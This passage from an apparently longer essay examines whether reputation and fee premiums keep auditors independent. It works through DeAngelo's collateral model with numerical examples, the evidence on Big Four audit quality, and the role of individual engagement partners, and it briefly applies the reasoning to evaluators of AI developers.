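The limited evidence somewhat favours Dye. Simunic and Stein mention an early study that found no low-balling among Australian companies with published fees, and the American companies in Barua and colleagues' sample also had to publish their audit fees. But neither study observed the auditors' costs, and weak competition would also explain the absence of discounts.

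The later profits are just as hard to measure. *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* (2018) cites a finding by Doogar and colleagues that clients with unexpectedly high audit fees tend to keep paying them after changing auditors. If the excess were mostly a quasi-rent, new auditors should have competed it away in their first bids. More likely, some companies are expensive to audit for reasons the data do not capture. A client's threat to leave may then be weaker than its fee suggests, but the auditor's loss if its other clients left may also be smaller than their fees suggest.

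If the threat of dismissal wore auditors down, their work might get worse the longer they kept a client. Bell and colleagues found such a decline in long relationships with private companies, but for companies registered with the American securities regulator, high-quality audits were most likely in very long relationships. However, Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, show that the usual tests are biased because they compare different pairs of clients and auditors instead of following the same pairs over time. An auditor and client that stay together for 20 years may have differed from the start from a pair that parted after three.

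### Other clients as collateral

DeAngelo's paper on auditor size treats the quasi-rents from all of an auditor's other clients as collateral against giving way to one of them. In a simple example, each client is worth $1 million in future quasi-rents, the same as in the audit firm with a $20 million franchise. One client wants the auditor to overlook an overstated profit and will leave if the auditor refuses. If the auditor gives way, it keeps the client but runs a 10% risk of being found out and losing every client.

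| Number of clients | Expected value if it refuses | Expected value if it gives way |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $4m | $4.5m |
| 10 | $9m | $9m |
| 20 | $19m | $18m |

With 20 clients, a self-interested auditor refuses. Refusing costs $1 million for certain, while giving way carries a 10% risk of losing $20 million, an expected loss of $2 million. With five clients, the expected loss from giving way is only $500,000, so the auditor does what the client wants.

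More generally, write N for the number of clients, V for the value of each one, and d for the detection probability. Refusing leaves the auditor with (N − 1)V, and giving way leaves it with (1 − d)NV on average. Refusing is at least as good when

detection probability × number of clients ≥ 1.

V drops out of this condition, so making every client more valuable would not make the auditor more independent. If each were worth $2 million, the firm with 20 clients would compare $38 million from refusing with $36 million from giving way and still refuse, while the firm with five would still give way. In the general bond condition, a higher premium deters skimping because the money saved by skimping stays the same, but here the client's threat grows in proportion to the collateral.

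The calculation assumes that a disappointed client always leaves. If the chance were only 50%, refusing would cost $500,000 on average, and even the firm with five clients would have nothing to gain by giving way. A client that dismisses its auditor has to pay for a new one to learn the business, and investors may ask why it made the change. But the threat to leave is still credible. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, cite research showing that companies are more likely to change auditor after receiving a going-concern report, which warns of substantial doubt that the company can survive another year.

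### When one client is worth half the total

Real clients differ in size. Suppose the firm's total is still $20 million, but one of its 20 clients is worth $10 million and the other 19 split the rest equally. If the firm refuses the large client, it has $10 million left. If it gives way, it can expect $18 million, so it would give way. With the same reputation at stake, it would still refuse any of the small clients, since each is worth only about $526,000.

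A selfish auditor resists pressure from a client only if the chance of discovery is at least as large as that client's share of the total value of the auditor's clients. With 20 equal clients, each share is 5%, so a 10% chance of discovery is enough. For a client worth half the total, the chance would have to be at least 50%. The number of clients is therefore a good guide to independence only when they are of similar size. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so an evaluator that works for them is likely to have clients with large shares.

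Some rules already follow this logic. Reynolds and Francis cite an Australian auditing standard that suggests one client should provide no more than roughly 15% of an office's fees. By the calculation above, a client at that limit could still sway a selfish auditor unless the chance of discovery were at least 15%. Arruñada instead favours disclosure, so that auditors whose fees are spread widely across clients can benefit from that spread in the market.

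For the largest firms, even the biggest client's share seems tiny. Reynolds and Francis studied American companies audited in 1996 by the Big Five, the leading firms before Andersen's collapse. Each firm's biggest client made up less than 0.2% of the total sales of the companies it audited. A selfish firm would refuse such a client even if the chance of discovery were only one in 500.

But local offices, not whole firms, deal with clients and issue the reports. In the study, 499 offices audited 6,747 listed companies, an average of 13.5 each. On Reynolds and Francis's measure, a typical client made up about 8% of its office's total, and some offices had only one listed client. Losing a large client could leave an office with fewer staff and lower-paid partners, even if it had little effect on the national firm.

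Reynolds and Francis studied 2,439 companies that were losing money or cash, 224 of which had received a going-concern report. After allowing for financial health, size and earlier warnings, they found that auditors were slightly more likely to give these reports to the clients that mattered most to their office. If dependence made auditors lenient, those clients should have received fewer. The result was weak, since chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong about 6% of the time.

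They found clearer evidence in accruals, the accounting entries that make reported profit differ from cash received. Accruals often rest on managers' estimates, so large unexplained ones may mean that managers are adjusting their profits. Among 4,952 companies, those that mattered more to their auditor's office had smaller unexplained accruals. They estimated that when a client's share of the office was ten percentage points higher, its unexplained accruals were smaller by about 0.4% of its assets, compared with an average of 8.7%. When they measured each client's importance to the whole firm instead of the office, it was no longer related to going-concern reports.

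Reynolds and Francis think auditors are stricter with important clients because failure there would be more damaging. They give the example of General Motors, where a lawsuit over a fall of only 10% in market value would have exceeded the yearly worldwide revenue of any Big Five firm. This partly answers the problem of the client worth half the total. My calculation used the same 10% chance of discovery for every client, but journalists, regulators and lawyers probably look harder at a large company that fails. The chance of discovery may therefore rise with the client's share, though not necessarily as fast.

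Their measure works poorly for clients that dominate an office. They had no fee data, so they used the logarithm of each client's sales, which shrinks large differences. A company with $1 billion in sales counts as only one and a half times as important as one with $10 million. The measure therefore depends much more on how many listed clients an office has than on any client's true share of the fees. The results held when they left out offices with fewer than three clients, but those results are weak evidence of whether an auditor would stand up to a client that paid half its income.

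Later studies have found different results in different periods and countries. Earlier research had found that American auditors became stricter with important clients after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the regulation of auditing. Kao, Li and Zhang, in *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity*, extended the data to 2011 and found little relationship between a client's importance and the auditor's strictness after 2003, so the change was probably a temporary reaction to public scrutiny. Hossain, Coulton and Wang (2023), in *Client Importance and Audit Quality at the Individual Audit Partner*, measured how much of each partner's fee income came from each client and found that more important clients received more going-concern opinions and had smaller unexplained accruals.

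Evidence from China fits the theory best, because auditors' behaviour changed when the law did. Chen, Sun and Wu, in *Client importance, institutional improvements, and audit quality in China*, found that between 1995 and 2000, individual auditors were less likely to express reservations about the accounts of clients that mattered more to them. Between 2001 and 2004, after legal and regulatory changes that favoured investors, they were more likely to do so. This suggests that auditors give way to important clients when they have little to fear. It does not show whether they came to fear the new rules or the loss of their reputation.

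### Does having more to lose make an auditor look harder?

DeAngelo's definition of audit quality covers both discovering a breach and reporting it. The argument about collateral applies directly to reporting, because the auditor in the example already knows the profit is overstated. Simunic and Stein complained that the link between collateral and discovering errors was very vague.

Having more clients also discourages skimping, but the effect is weaker. The audit firm that could save $400,000 per client by skimping stayed honest only if the chance of exposure was at least 40%. This threshold is the same for a firm of any size, because the savings and the franchise both grow with the number of clients. A larger firm is safer only because, if it skimped, it would have more careless audits that could be exposed. If each careless audit had an independent 10% chance of exposure, a firm with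 five clients would face a 41% chance that at least one was discovered, and a firm with 20 would face an 88% chance. Both would do the work properly. If the chance for each audit were only 2%, which may be more realistic for skimping, the figures would be about 10% and 33%, and both firms would skimp.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Audit Office Size, Audit Quality, and Audit Pricing*, found that larger local offices gave better audits, as DeAngelo would predict. But a large office also has more specialists for its auditors to consult, so its better work could come from greater skill rather than collateral.

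### How much of the collateral is really at risk

Simunic and Stein also thought it extreme to assume that an auditor caught cheating loses all its other clients. In their own model, auditors occupy different positions in the market, and some clients are content with a less credible one. A disgraced auditor might therefore keep some of its business. If the firm with 20 clients lost only half of them when caught, giving in to a client would leave it with $19 million on average, the same as refusing, so it would have no financial reason to refuse.

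The loss of clients may also be mostly local. Reynolds and Francis cite earlier research on audits that the American securities regulator had judged deficient. It found that the offices responsible had more trouble keeping and attracting clients than other offices of the same firm. If only local clients leave, DeAngelo's condition should count only the office's clients. An average office with 13.5 equal clients would still refuse to give in at a 10% chance of discovery, but one with fewer than ten would not, even if it belonged to a very large firm.

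Simunic and Stein also object that an auditor's collateral shrinks as it recovers its first-year discounts. In the table of fees, the auditor has $200,000 to lose at the start of the second year but only $100,000 at the start of the third. They note that auditors and clients stay together for about 20 years on average, so many relationships may have little profit left. This is a problem when both sides know the relationship will end soon. If the client can always renew for another year, the incumbent keeps its cost advantage and the future profits do not run out. The riskiest case would be a firm that has just won a large client while most of its old ones are about to leave, because the new client's threat is then strongest and the firm has the least collateral.

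Finally, Simunic and Stein doubted that collateral matters much for reporting. An auditor who hides a known material error commits fraud, and they argued that the prospect of prison or losing the licence to practise probably outweighs any concern about quasi-rents. Large and small firms would then be equally unlikely to do it. That is plausible for blatant lies, but a lot of pressure from clients concerns estimates, such as how many customers will never pay their bills, and an auditor who accepts an optimistic figure can usually defend it as a matter of judgment. Simunic and Stein treat such cases as tests of ability, but an able auditor also knows which figure the client would prefer, and a prosecutor is unlikely to prove that choosing it was dishonest.

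## Do the higher fees of the largest audit firms reflect better audits?

If the reputational bond works in auditing, the most trusted firms should charge more than their work costs and take care not to lose that extra income. The Big Four do charge more than other firms for similar clients, and many studies find that their clients publish more reliable accounts. But high fees and reliable accounts can each have several causes. Holm (2024) notes in *The Big 4 effect for new audit services* that researchers broadly agree that the fee premium exists but still disagree about whether it reflects quality.

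### What the extra fee might pay for

Average fees are a poor guide to how much extra the Big Four charge, because the Big Four have the biggest clients. According to Ideagen's *Audit Fee Trends*, companies registered with the American securities regulator paid their auditors an average of $3.26 million in 2024, while PwC's clients paid an average of $5.5 million. Researchers therefore estimate what a company of a given size, complexity, financial health, industry and city would normally pay, and call anything an auditor charges above that a fee premium.

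*Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* estimated these premiums for 378 audit firms, using the fees that 5,443 American companies paid between 2006 and 2014. Its figures imply that the Big Four charged about 29% more than the average of three second-tier firms (Grant Thornton, BDO and McGladrey) and more than twice as much as the smallest firms. Fees differed little among the Big Four; PwC, the most expensive, charged about 6% more than KPMG, the cheapest.

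Published estimates of the largest firms' fee premium are probably a little too high. Hay and Knechel (2017), in *Meta-regression in auditing research*, analysed the results of many earlier studies together and found publication bias, meaning that studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't. The bias was stronger among researchers affiliated with the Big N firms. After Hay and Knechel allowed for it, a premium remained, most reliably in studies of the American market and the private sector.

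This fee premium differs from Klein and Leffler's price premium, which is what the auditor has left after paying for the quality it promised. If a Big Four firm charges more because its staff are better trained or work longer hours, the extra money goes on wages. If the firm lost the client, it would lose that income but also avoid the cost, so that part of the fee adds nothing to the bond.

Part of the fee may work like insurance, because a firm that expects more claims has to charge more to cover them. *Does Size Still Matter?* (Zhang and Huang, 2025) describes the "deep pocket" theory, in which plaintiffs prefer to sue large audit firms because those firms can afford larger settlements. Fees may also be higher because some clients are riskier or harder to audit than researchers' data show.

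The rest may come from market power. In 2024, the Big Four earned 98% of the audit fees paid by the FTSE 350, the largest companies listed in London, according to *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025) by the FRC, Britain's audit regulator. Twenty-nine of those companies changed auditor that year, all from one Big Four firm to another. Income from market power is a quasi-rent, but it may be a poor bond, because a company that feels it has only four auditors to choose from might stay with one of them even after a scandal.

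The example from Klein and Leffler's model gives a rough upper limit on how much the premium could deter skimping. In that example, a careful audit cost $900,000 and skimping saved $400,000. Suppose smaller firms charge exactly $900,000 and a Big Four firm charges 29% more for the same work at the same cost, a premium of $261,000 per client. At a 10% discount rate, that is enough to deter a selfish firm from skimping if the chance of discovery is at least 15%. If half of the extra fee pays for better staff or expected lawsuits, the chance of discovery has to be at least 31%.

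### Judging an audit from outside

DeAngelo's definition of audit quality has two parts, finding a breach and reporting it. Researchers cannot observe either one, so they look for signs of good or bad audit work in the client's accounts.

One common measure is discretionary accruals, which Reynolds and Francis took as a possible sign of adjusted profits. Researchers estimate the normal accruals for a company in the same line of business and count the rest as discretionary. In the sample used in *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?*, discretionary accruals averaged about 6% of assets. Much of that must be ordinary business that the estimate fails to capture. A fraud can also leave accruals looking normal, for example if managers invent both the sales and the bank balance.

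Restatements are stronger evidence, because the company admits that accounts its auditor approved were wrong. In the same sample, companies later told investors not to rely on 3.4% of their annual accounts. But somebody has to find the error first, so a careless audit counts as a good one if nobody ever does. Poor detection therefore weakens this research just as it weakens reputation as a bond.

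Going-concern opinions let researchers compare an auditor's warning with what happened to the company. An auditor can err by not warning about a company that collapses or by warning about one that survives. Counting warnings therefore doesn't show whether an auditor is strict or just too quick to warn. Going-concern opinions are also informative only for companies that might be in trouble.

Audit adjustments are corrections that the client makes to its accounts during the audit, before publishing them. Kowaleski (2022), in *Weak Incentives for Audit Quality*, regards them as a sound measure of audit quality because a material adjustment means that the audit improved the accounts. They come close to DeAngelo's definition, since the auditor must both find the error and get the client to correct it. But an auditor with careful clients has little to adjust, and a client that expects a strict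 audit may correct its books beforehand, so the best auditors could have the fewest adjustments. The data are also usually confidential.

### Comparing similar clients

Client selection affects all of these measures. Large, profitable companies tend to hire the Big Four, and they might publish reliable accounts whoever audited them. Researchers can adjust statistically for size and profitability, but the adjustment is partly guesswork if few Big Four clients resemble other auditors' clients in these respects.

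Propensity-score matching tries to avoid the guesswork by comparing only similar companies. The researcher first uses characteristics such as size, debt and profitability to estimate each company's chance of hiring a Big Four firm, which is its propensity score. The next step is to pair each Big Four client with another firm's client that has nearly the same score, and to discard companies that have no partner. An invented example with eight companies shows the effect:

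| Company | Auditor | Propensity score | Unexplained accruals (share of assets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Big Four | 95% | 2% |
| B | Big Four | 90% | 3% |
| C | Big Four | 60% | 5% |
| D | Big Four | 40% | 6% |
| E | Smaller firm | 62% | 5% |
| F | Smaller firm | 41% | 7% |
| G | Smaller firm | 15% | 9% |
| H | Smaller firm | 10% | 11% |

Across all eight companies, unexplained accruals average 4% for Big Four clients and 8% for the others. Only C and E, and D and F, are similar enough to pair. In those pairs, the averages are 5.5% for Big Four clients and 6% for the others, so the gap shrinks from four percentage points to half a point. Most of the original gap came from comparing A and B with G and H, which are quite different companies. But two pairs are very little evidence, and one unusual company could reverse the result.

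In 2011, Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang used this method to re-examine whether the Big Four did better audits, as most earlier studies had concluded. They looked at unexplained accruals, the return that investors require on a company's shares (its cost of equity), and the accuracy of analysts' profit forecasts. In the full sample, Big Four clients did better on all three. In the matched samples, none of the differences was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them. They suggested that the apparent advantage largely reflected the clients, particularly their size, but cautioned that they had not settled the question.

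The result of a matching study can depend on how close the researcher requires two scores to be and whether one company may serve as the partner for several others. DeFond, Erkens and Zhang (2017), in *Do Client Characteristics Really Drive the Big N Audit Quality Effect?*, therefore tried random combinations of such choices and kept those that produced groups with similar characteristics. For most of their four measures of audit quality, the majority of these combinations supported a Big N advantage, and they concluded that it was premature to say matching had eliminated it.

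The journal published a reply and a rejoinder together. In *Comment and Response*, Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and colleagues argued that matching reduced the estimated effect on accruals by 61% to 83% in their critics' own results. By then the argument had turned to how large an effect has to be to matter. DeFond and colleagues proposed a threshold of 0.3% to 0.5% of a company's assets, and Lawrence and colleagues implied that a difference of around 0.2% was too small to be economically significant.

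Cready (2020), in *The "Big N" Audit Quality Kerfuffle*, thought that this discussion of size should have come first. A statistically insignificant result may mean that there is no effect, or that the sample is too small to detect one. Matching discards most of the sample, so its estimates are less precise. Cready calculated the range of effects compatible with each of the 2011 figures.

After matching, the estimated cost of equity was about 0.21 percentage points lower for clients of the Big Four, compared with 0.37 points lower in the full sample. The data were compatible with anything from a slightly higher cost to one 0.62 points lower. For a company with a market value of $1 billion, a reduction of 0.62 points is worth $6.2 million a year, nearly twice the average American audit fee in 2024. About three quarters of the gap in forecast accuracy also remained after matching.

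With matching, the gap in accruals shrank from 1.79% of assets to about 0.18%, but 1.79% was an unusually high starting point. Cready notes that an earlier study by Butler, Leone and Willenborg estimated a gap of 0.2% without matching. In four of Cready's six comparisons of matched and unmatched estimates, the data were too imprecise to establish whether matching had reduced the largest firms' advantage at all.

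Cready's objection seems right, but it does not show that the older view is correct. The 2011 data are compatible with no Big Four advantage or with one large enough to matter. Even with a larger sample, researchers could match companies only on what they can see. Two companies of the same size and profitability may differ in how honest their managers are, and honest managers may prefer a strict auditor.

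### Accounting for what the data leave out

Li, McNichols and Raghunandan addressed the unseen differences by modelling both companies' choice of auditor and auditors' decisions to turn companies away. Such a model can use the rest of the market to separate selection from the auditor's influence. In a city with many attractive companies, for instance, a Big Four office may turn down one it would have accepted elsewhere, for reasons unrelated to that company's accounts.

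Their results have changed over time. In a working paper, *A two-sided matching model of the audit market for IPO firms* (2018), they studied companies selling shares to the public for the first time. They found selection, but even after they allowed for it, Big Four clients were significantly less likely to restate their accounts. The published paper, *Two-Sided Matching in the Audit Market* (2025), examined serious restatements and serious exchanges of letters with the American securities regulator about a company's accounts. The Big Four's advantage on these measures weakened or disappeared once they allowed for selection on both visible and hidden characteristics.

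In *Do Big 4 Auditors Enhance Audit Quality?*, Chen, Krishnan and colleagues (2020) measured one of the hidden characteristics directly, the quality of a company's accounts before the audit, using confidential data from the Chinese accounting profession's national institute. Big Four clients published better accounts than other companies, but their accounts were already better before the audit. After allowing for this, Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in earnings management or restatements. The Big Four were also less likely than other audit firms to make adjustments that reduced a client's profit.

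This unfavorable result may understate the Big Four's influence. If companies prepare their books more carefully because they expect a strict audit, the draft accounts already reflect part of the auditor's effect, and controlling for those accounts removes that part from the estimate. Cready's warning about insignificant results also applies here.

China may also be a poor guide to other countries. Zhang and Huang report that the Big Four audit less than 10% of its listed companies. They repeated a 2008 study that found larger Chinese audit firms were more likely to issue modified opinions (those with a reservation or an explanatory note). In 9,393 company-years from 2017 to 2019, they found no significant relationship between the audit firm's size and such opinions. Smaller Chinese firms could have caught up, but the number of modified opinions is an ambiguous measure of audit quality, as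 the Norwegian evidence below shows.

### When the auditor changes and the client stays the same

The cleanest comparisons come from clients that acquired a Big Four auditor without seeking one. In *Big N Auditors and Audit Quality*, Jiang, Wang and Wang (2019) identified 331 companies whose smaller auditor had been bought by a Big N firm. They compared the change in these companies' audit quality with the change at similar companies over the same period, to exclude any general improvement in auditing. Quality rose after the acquisitions. Mergers between smaller firms had little effect, which suggests that size alone did not cause the improvement.

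They also found that the clients' share prices did not react significantly when the acquisitions became public. This fits poorly with McLennan and Park's model, in which sound companies pay more for a trusted auditor because investors reward them for it. If investors did not value the better audits, it is unclear why clients would pay extra. Perhaps investors had not noticed who the new auditor was, or the benefit was too small to distinguish from ordinary movements in the share price.

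Che, Hope and Langli (2020), in *How Big-4 Firms Improve Audit Quality*, also kept the individual auditor the same. They used Norwegian data that identify the partner in charge of each audit. When partners moved to a Big Four firm, their clients often went with them. Most of the moves resulted from mergers, and nearly all the clients followed in those cases. Che and colleagues could therefore compare the same partner auditing the same private company before and after the move.

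The audits improved. According to BI Norwegian Business School's research summary, *Why the Big Four provide higher quality audits* (2020), going-concern warnings became better at predicting which companies would be in financial distress within a year, and earnings management decreased. The partners also issued fewer modified opinions because their clients complied with the rules more often. By Zhang and Huang's measure, this would have been a decline in quality. Fees also rose after the move.

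Both studies provide better evidence of cause than matching does, and they suggest that at least part of the Big Four advantage is real for ordinary clients. But they concern clients that smaller firms had been able to handle. Hardly any firm outside the Big Four audits multinational banks, so the studies cannot show whether a Big Four firm audits them better than a smaller firm would.

A Big Four background can also raise an auditor's fees without visibly improving the audits. The American Accounting Association's *The Market Premium for Audit Partners with Big 4 Experience* summarises a study of partners at smaller firms. Those who had worked for the Big Four charged fees 17% to 26% higher, but the researchers found no consistent evidence that their audits were better. Clients may be paying for experience that the usual measures of quality miss, or for the credential itself.

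### Looking for the rents

The theory concerns what a firm earns above its costs, which very few studies have measured. *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* came closer to measuring it by splitting each unexpected fee into two parts. The auditor premium is how much more a firm charges all its clients than other firms would charge similar companies. The engagement premium is how much more it charges a particular client than it charges comparable clients of its own. Earlier research had usually combined the two and reached conflicting results about whether high fees went with good audits.

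The auditor premium does seem to depend on the auditor. When companies switched firms, their fees moved a little over half of the way from the old firm's premium to the new firm's. Higher auditor premiums also predicted better audits, as measured by restatements. For each increase of one standard deviation in the premium (roughly 0.3 on a scale where 0.1 means fees about 10% higher), restatements were less likely by 16% to 26% of their average rate. Higher engagement premiums did not predict fewer restatements, and in one test they were associated with more. An unusually large bill is therefore more likely to reflect a difficult client than an especially careful audit.

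Client selection could explain this if the more expensive auditors had the best-run clients. To check, the researchers looked at quarterly accounts, which auditors do not formally audit. Clients of the more expensive firms had to correct these more often, so they seem to have been worse at keeping accounts. Chen and colleagues found the opposite in China. In the American data, selection probably made the expensive auditors look slightly worse than they were.

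Within the Big Four and within the second tier, the researchers found no link between an auditor's premium and its quality, probably because firms in each group charge similar prices and do similar work. The overall link also weakened over time, as the quality of different firms' audits converged between 2006 and 2014 while the differences in their prices persisted. In the later years, clients became more likely to dismiss auditors that charged a high premium. This is roughly what one would expect if regular inspections by the American audit regulator had raised standards at the weaker firms, leaving Big Four clients paying for a smaller advantage.

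An auditor premium is part of the price of an audit, and the researchers expected it to cover higher salaries, technology and training. Profit is closer to what the theory requires. American audit firms do not publish their accounts, but large British ones have to. Chen, Elemes and colleagues (2022) were therefore able to study 58 British firms over the years 2008 to 2020 in *Audit-Firm Profitability*.

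The Big Four had higher profit margins than the other firms. More profitable firms, whether or not they belonged to the Big Four, had clients with less earnings management and fewer restatements. These firms were also more willing to qualify their opinions, and they reported more key audit matters, the areas of the accounts where the auditor saw the greatest risk of error. Neither revenue nor cost alone was consistently related to quality. The results held when Chen and colleagues tracked changes within the same audit firm and the same client, so they do not merely reflect a permanent difference between good firms and bad ones.

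Chen and colleagues found that audit quality rose with a firm's profitability, as the theory of the bond predicts, but they give two explanations. A profitable firm can afford better staff and systems. Its partners may also find it easier to resist pressure, because more of their pay comes from the whole firm's profits and less depends on keeping any one client. The second explanation resembles DeAngelo's argument that an auditor's other clients serve as collateral. Quality rose more steeply with profitability for large, influential clients, where the pressure to give way and the damage from a scandal should both be greatest. That fits the second explanation slightly better, although a firm might also send its best people to its most important clients.

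Profit is also an imperfect measure of the bond. In a partnership, it includes payment for the partners' own work, which they could sell to another employer. It also includes income from clients who would stay through a scandal. So although the British study shows that profitable firms do better audits, it doesn't show how much of their profit they would lose by doing bad ones.

### Skill or fear of loss?

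Che and colleagues found evidence for three reasons why the Big Four do better audits, and two of them do not depend on reputation acting as a bond. The Big Four recruited partners who were already better than their peers, and those partners then spent more hours on professional training. They improved most when they joined the largest offices, where there are more experts to consult. *Brain Drain or Brain Gain?* also points to talent. It found that audit quality at local firms in China fell after a Big Four firm opened its first office in their city, perhaps because the new office hired their best staff.

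The third reason was stronger supervision and incentives. Companies whose partners moved to a Big Four firm immediately became more punctual in filing their accounts, while the other improvements came gradually, as they would if the partners were learning. Meeting a deadline takes no new skills, so the firm had apparently started to insist on it. It may insist to protect its reputation, but it may also fear lawsuits or simply be well managed.

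A better way to separate skill from fear is to look at countries where the same firms have less to lose. Francis and Wang (2008), in *The Effect of Investor Protection and Big 4 Audits on Earnings Quality*, reasoned that if the Big Four are careful to protect their brand from scandals and lawsuits, their advantage should be greatest in countries with strong investor protection. They found that the Big Four were no better than other firms where the risk of litigation was low. *Big 4 conservatism around the world* reached a similar conclusion about conservatism, which means recognising bad news in the accounts more readily than good news. The Big Four were more conservative than other auditors only in countries where the risks to their finances and reputation were high.

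Kowaleski cites two other studies that support the same conclusion. Ke, Lennox and Xin found in 2015 that the Big Four did worse audits for companies listed only in mainland China than for those also listed in Hong Kong, where legal institutions were stronger. Van Tendeloo and Vanstraelen found in 2008 that large firms gave private European companies better audits only where somebody was likely to detect a misstatement. The bond condition predicts this pattern.

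Kowaleski's own results suggest the opposite. They concern American broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or themselves and must by law have an annual audit. Most are privately owned and can keep nearly all of their accounts confidential. The regulator publishes inspection results without naming the auditors. Kowaleski found only nine court cases with an opinion against a broker-dealer's auditor in 43 years, a period in which auditors issued more than 100,000 reports. Broker-dealers' auditors therefore have little reason to worry about their reputation or lawsuits.

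Broker-dealers that moved to a larger audit firm became more likely to make a material correction to their accounts, and those that moved to a smaller firm became less likely to. This suggests that fear is not the only reason auditors take care, because if it were, large firms should have done no better than small ones. Cleaner clients are unlikely to explain the result, since Kowaleski compared accounts before and after the audit and allowed for earlier corrections.

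The two sets of results are compatible if large firms have both more skill and more to lose. A firm may also develop strict procedures for its listed clients, where a scandal would be ruinous, and then use them for all its clients because running two systems is inconvenient. Its need to protect its reputation with listed clients would then improve its audits of other clients, even though it has no reputation to protect in that market. This explanation is appealing, but none of these studies tested it.

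In the international comparisons, countries where investors can easily sue an auditor also tend to be countries where an auditor would lose clients after a scandal, so the studies cannot separate the effect of legal liability from that of reputation. Staff experience may also vary between countries, because the Big Four are networks of national firms. There is reasonable evidence that auditors take more care when they have more to fear, but much less evidence that they fear losing their fee premium. To establish that, a researcher would need to compare equally skilled firms that face the same courts and differ only in how much of their future income depends on their reputation.

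The cause matters to anyone who hopes to make evaluators more careful by paying them above cost. If the Big Four do better work because they would lose more if caught doing a bad audit, a higher fee could help even if the partners kept all of it. If the reason is better training, the extra money helps only when the firm spends it on training.

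## Does the reputation at stake belong to the firm or to the person?

Investors trust an audit because of the firm's name, but one person usually decides whether to give way to a client. At a large firm, that person is the engagement partner, a senior auditor who co-owns the firm, leads the audit and answers for the opinion. *Going Big, Going Small, Strategies for Researching Audit Quality* (Francis, 2022) gives the example of Deloitte's Seattle office, which led the audit of Microsoft under a single engagement partner for a worldwide fee of $52 million. That is about 0.1% of Deloitte's global revenue, so the firm could easily survive losing the client, but the audit is probably a large part of the Seattle partner's job.

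### A small share of a large loss

At a 10% chance of exposure, the audit firm with 20 clients worth $1 million each does better to refuse the one that wants it to overlook an overstated profit. But suppose the engagement partner receives 5% of the firm's profits, and a bonus of $100,000 for keeping the client:

| | Partner refuses | Partner gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the firm | $19m | $18m |
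| Partner's 5% share | $950,000 | $900,000 |
| Bonus | 0 | $100,000 |
| Partner's total | $950,000 | $1,000,000 |

The partner gains $50,000 from a choice that costs the firm $1 million. The table leaves out the bonus's own small effect on profits. Any bonus above $50,000 would tempt a selfish partner. Instead of cash, it could be a promotion or just the security of having enough clients to justify a place in the partnership.

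Audit firms need to keep their clients to stay in business, so they have a reason to reward partners who keep them, though they could stop doing so. Francis describes a survey of 1,608 partners and managers at the ten largest Dutch audit firms, in which those with stronger commercial skills received better performance assessments, as did those with stronger technical skills.

A partner has more reason to please a client when upsetting it could mean losing other clients too. Hossain, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Networked Clients' Economic Importance on Audit Quality*, studied Australian partners whose clients had a director in common on their audit committees, which oversee the audit and help choose the auditor. Partners whose fees depended more on the connected companies were less likely to give a struggling client its first going-concern warning, and their clients had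 larger unexplained accruals. Both results held when the researchers compared companies that were equally likely to have such connections.

This seems to conflict with the other Australian finding, that partners are stricter with individual clients who matter more to them. The likely explanation is that a bad audit of an important client exposes the partner to a lawsuit over that client, while the connected companies have no particular reason to sue. Connections therefore raise the cost of being strict more than the cost of a bad audit. If four of the firm's 20 clients would leave together, refusing one of them would cost $4 million, while giving way would still cost only $2 million on average, so even the firm as a whole would do better by giving way.

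### Sharing a name

A partner with a 5% share bears only 5% of the damage to the firm's name, and the other partners bear the rest. Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (a 1993 working paper, published as a journal article in 1996) is the standard analysis of this problem, and it defines a group's reputation as the average past behaviour of its members. Collective reputation matters when outsiders can see individual behaviour imperfectly, because they wouldn't need the group's reputation if they could see everything each member had done, and no selfish member would protect it if they could see nothing.

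In Tirole's model of a firm, customers know the average quality of its past work but not who did which job. Some workers are always careful, some never are, and the rest are careful only when it pays. Workers in this last group know that one bad job will hardly affect what customers think of the firm, but they stay careful because the firm might find out and fire them.

The threat of dismissal works only if the job is worth keeping. Suppose skimping saves a worker effort worth $50,000 and carries a 10% chance of dismissal. At a firm with a good name, the job might be worth $1 million more over a career than the worker's next best option. The expected loss from skimping is then $100,000, so the worker takes care. At a firm with a bad name, customers pay less and the job might be worth only $100,000 more. The expected loss is then $10,000, so the worker skimps. Two firms with the same kinds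 of people and the same rules can therefore end up with opposite habits that match what their customers expect.

A firm's bad reputation can also outlast the people who caused it. Tirole considers a firm that goes through a period of lax management, after which the workers who cut corners have nothing to gain by reforming. New recruits join a firm that customers already distrust, so they have little reason to be careful either. If the firm dismisses only the workers it catches, it may never recover. The only way to recover may be to dismiss everyone, including the honest workers, if the firm can afford to.

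Tirole assumes that the firm has some chance of discovering bad work and always acts on what it discovers. In a partnership, this often means that one partner has to report another. With 20 equal partners in the example firm, each of the other 19 would be $50,000 better off if their colleague refused the client. Together they have plenty of reason to intervene, but reporting a colleague is unpleasant, and each would prefer somebody else to do it.

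### What changes when the partner has a name

Until 2017, American audit reports identified the firm but not the engagement partner. *What's in a Name?* (Basu and Shekhar, 2017) argues that naming the partner makes the loss of reputation more personal, but also gives colleagues less reason to report one another.

They illustrate the first effect with a firm of two workers. Some workers are incorruptible, and others do good work only when it is profitable. Customers pay more when they think their worker is more likely to be incorruptible. Suppose they put that chance at 80% at first, so a customer pays 80% of the full fee. Good work always succeeds and bad work fails half the time. After the first job, there is an even chance that the two workers swap places.

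If the workers are anonymous, the customer learns from a failure that one of them is corruptible, but not whether that worker is still on the job. The customer's estimate falls from 80% to 40%. If the customer knows their names, the estimate falls to zero for the worker who failed and stays at 80% for the other. If workers keep three quarters of the fee from their own jobs, an anonymous worker will do good work when the extra effort costs up to 10% of the full fee, and a named worker will when it costs up to 15%.

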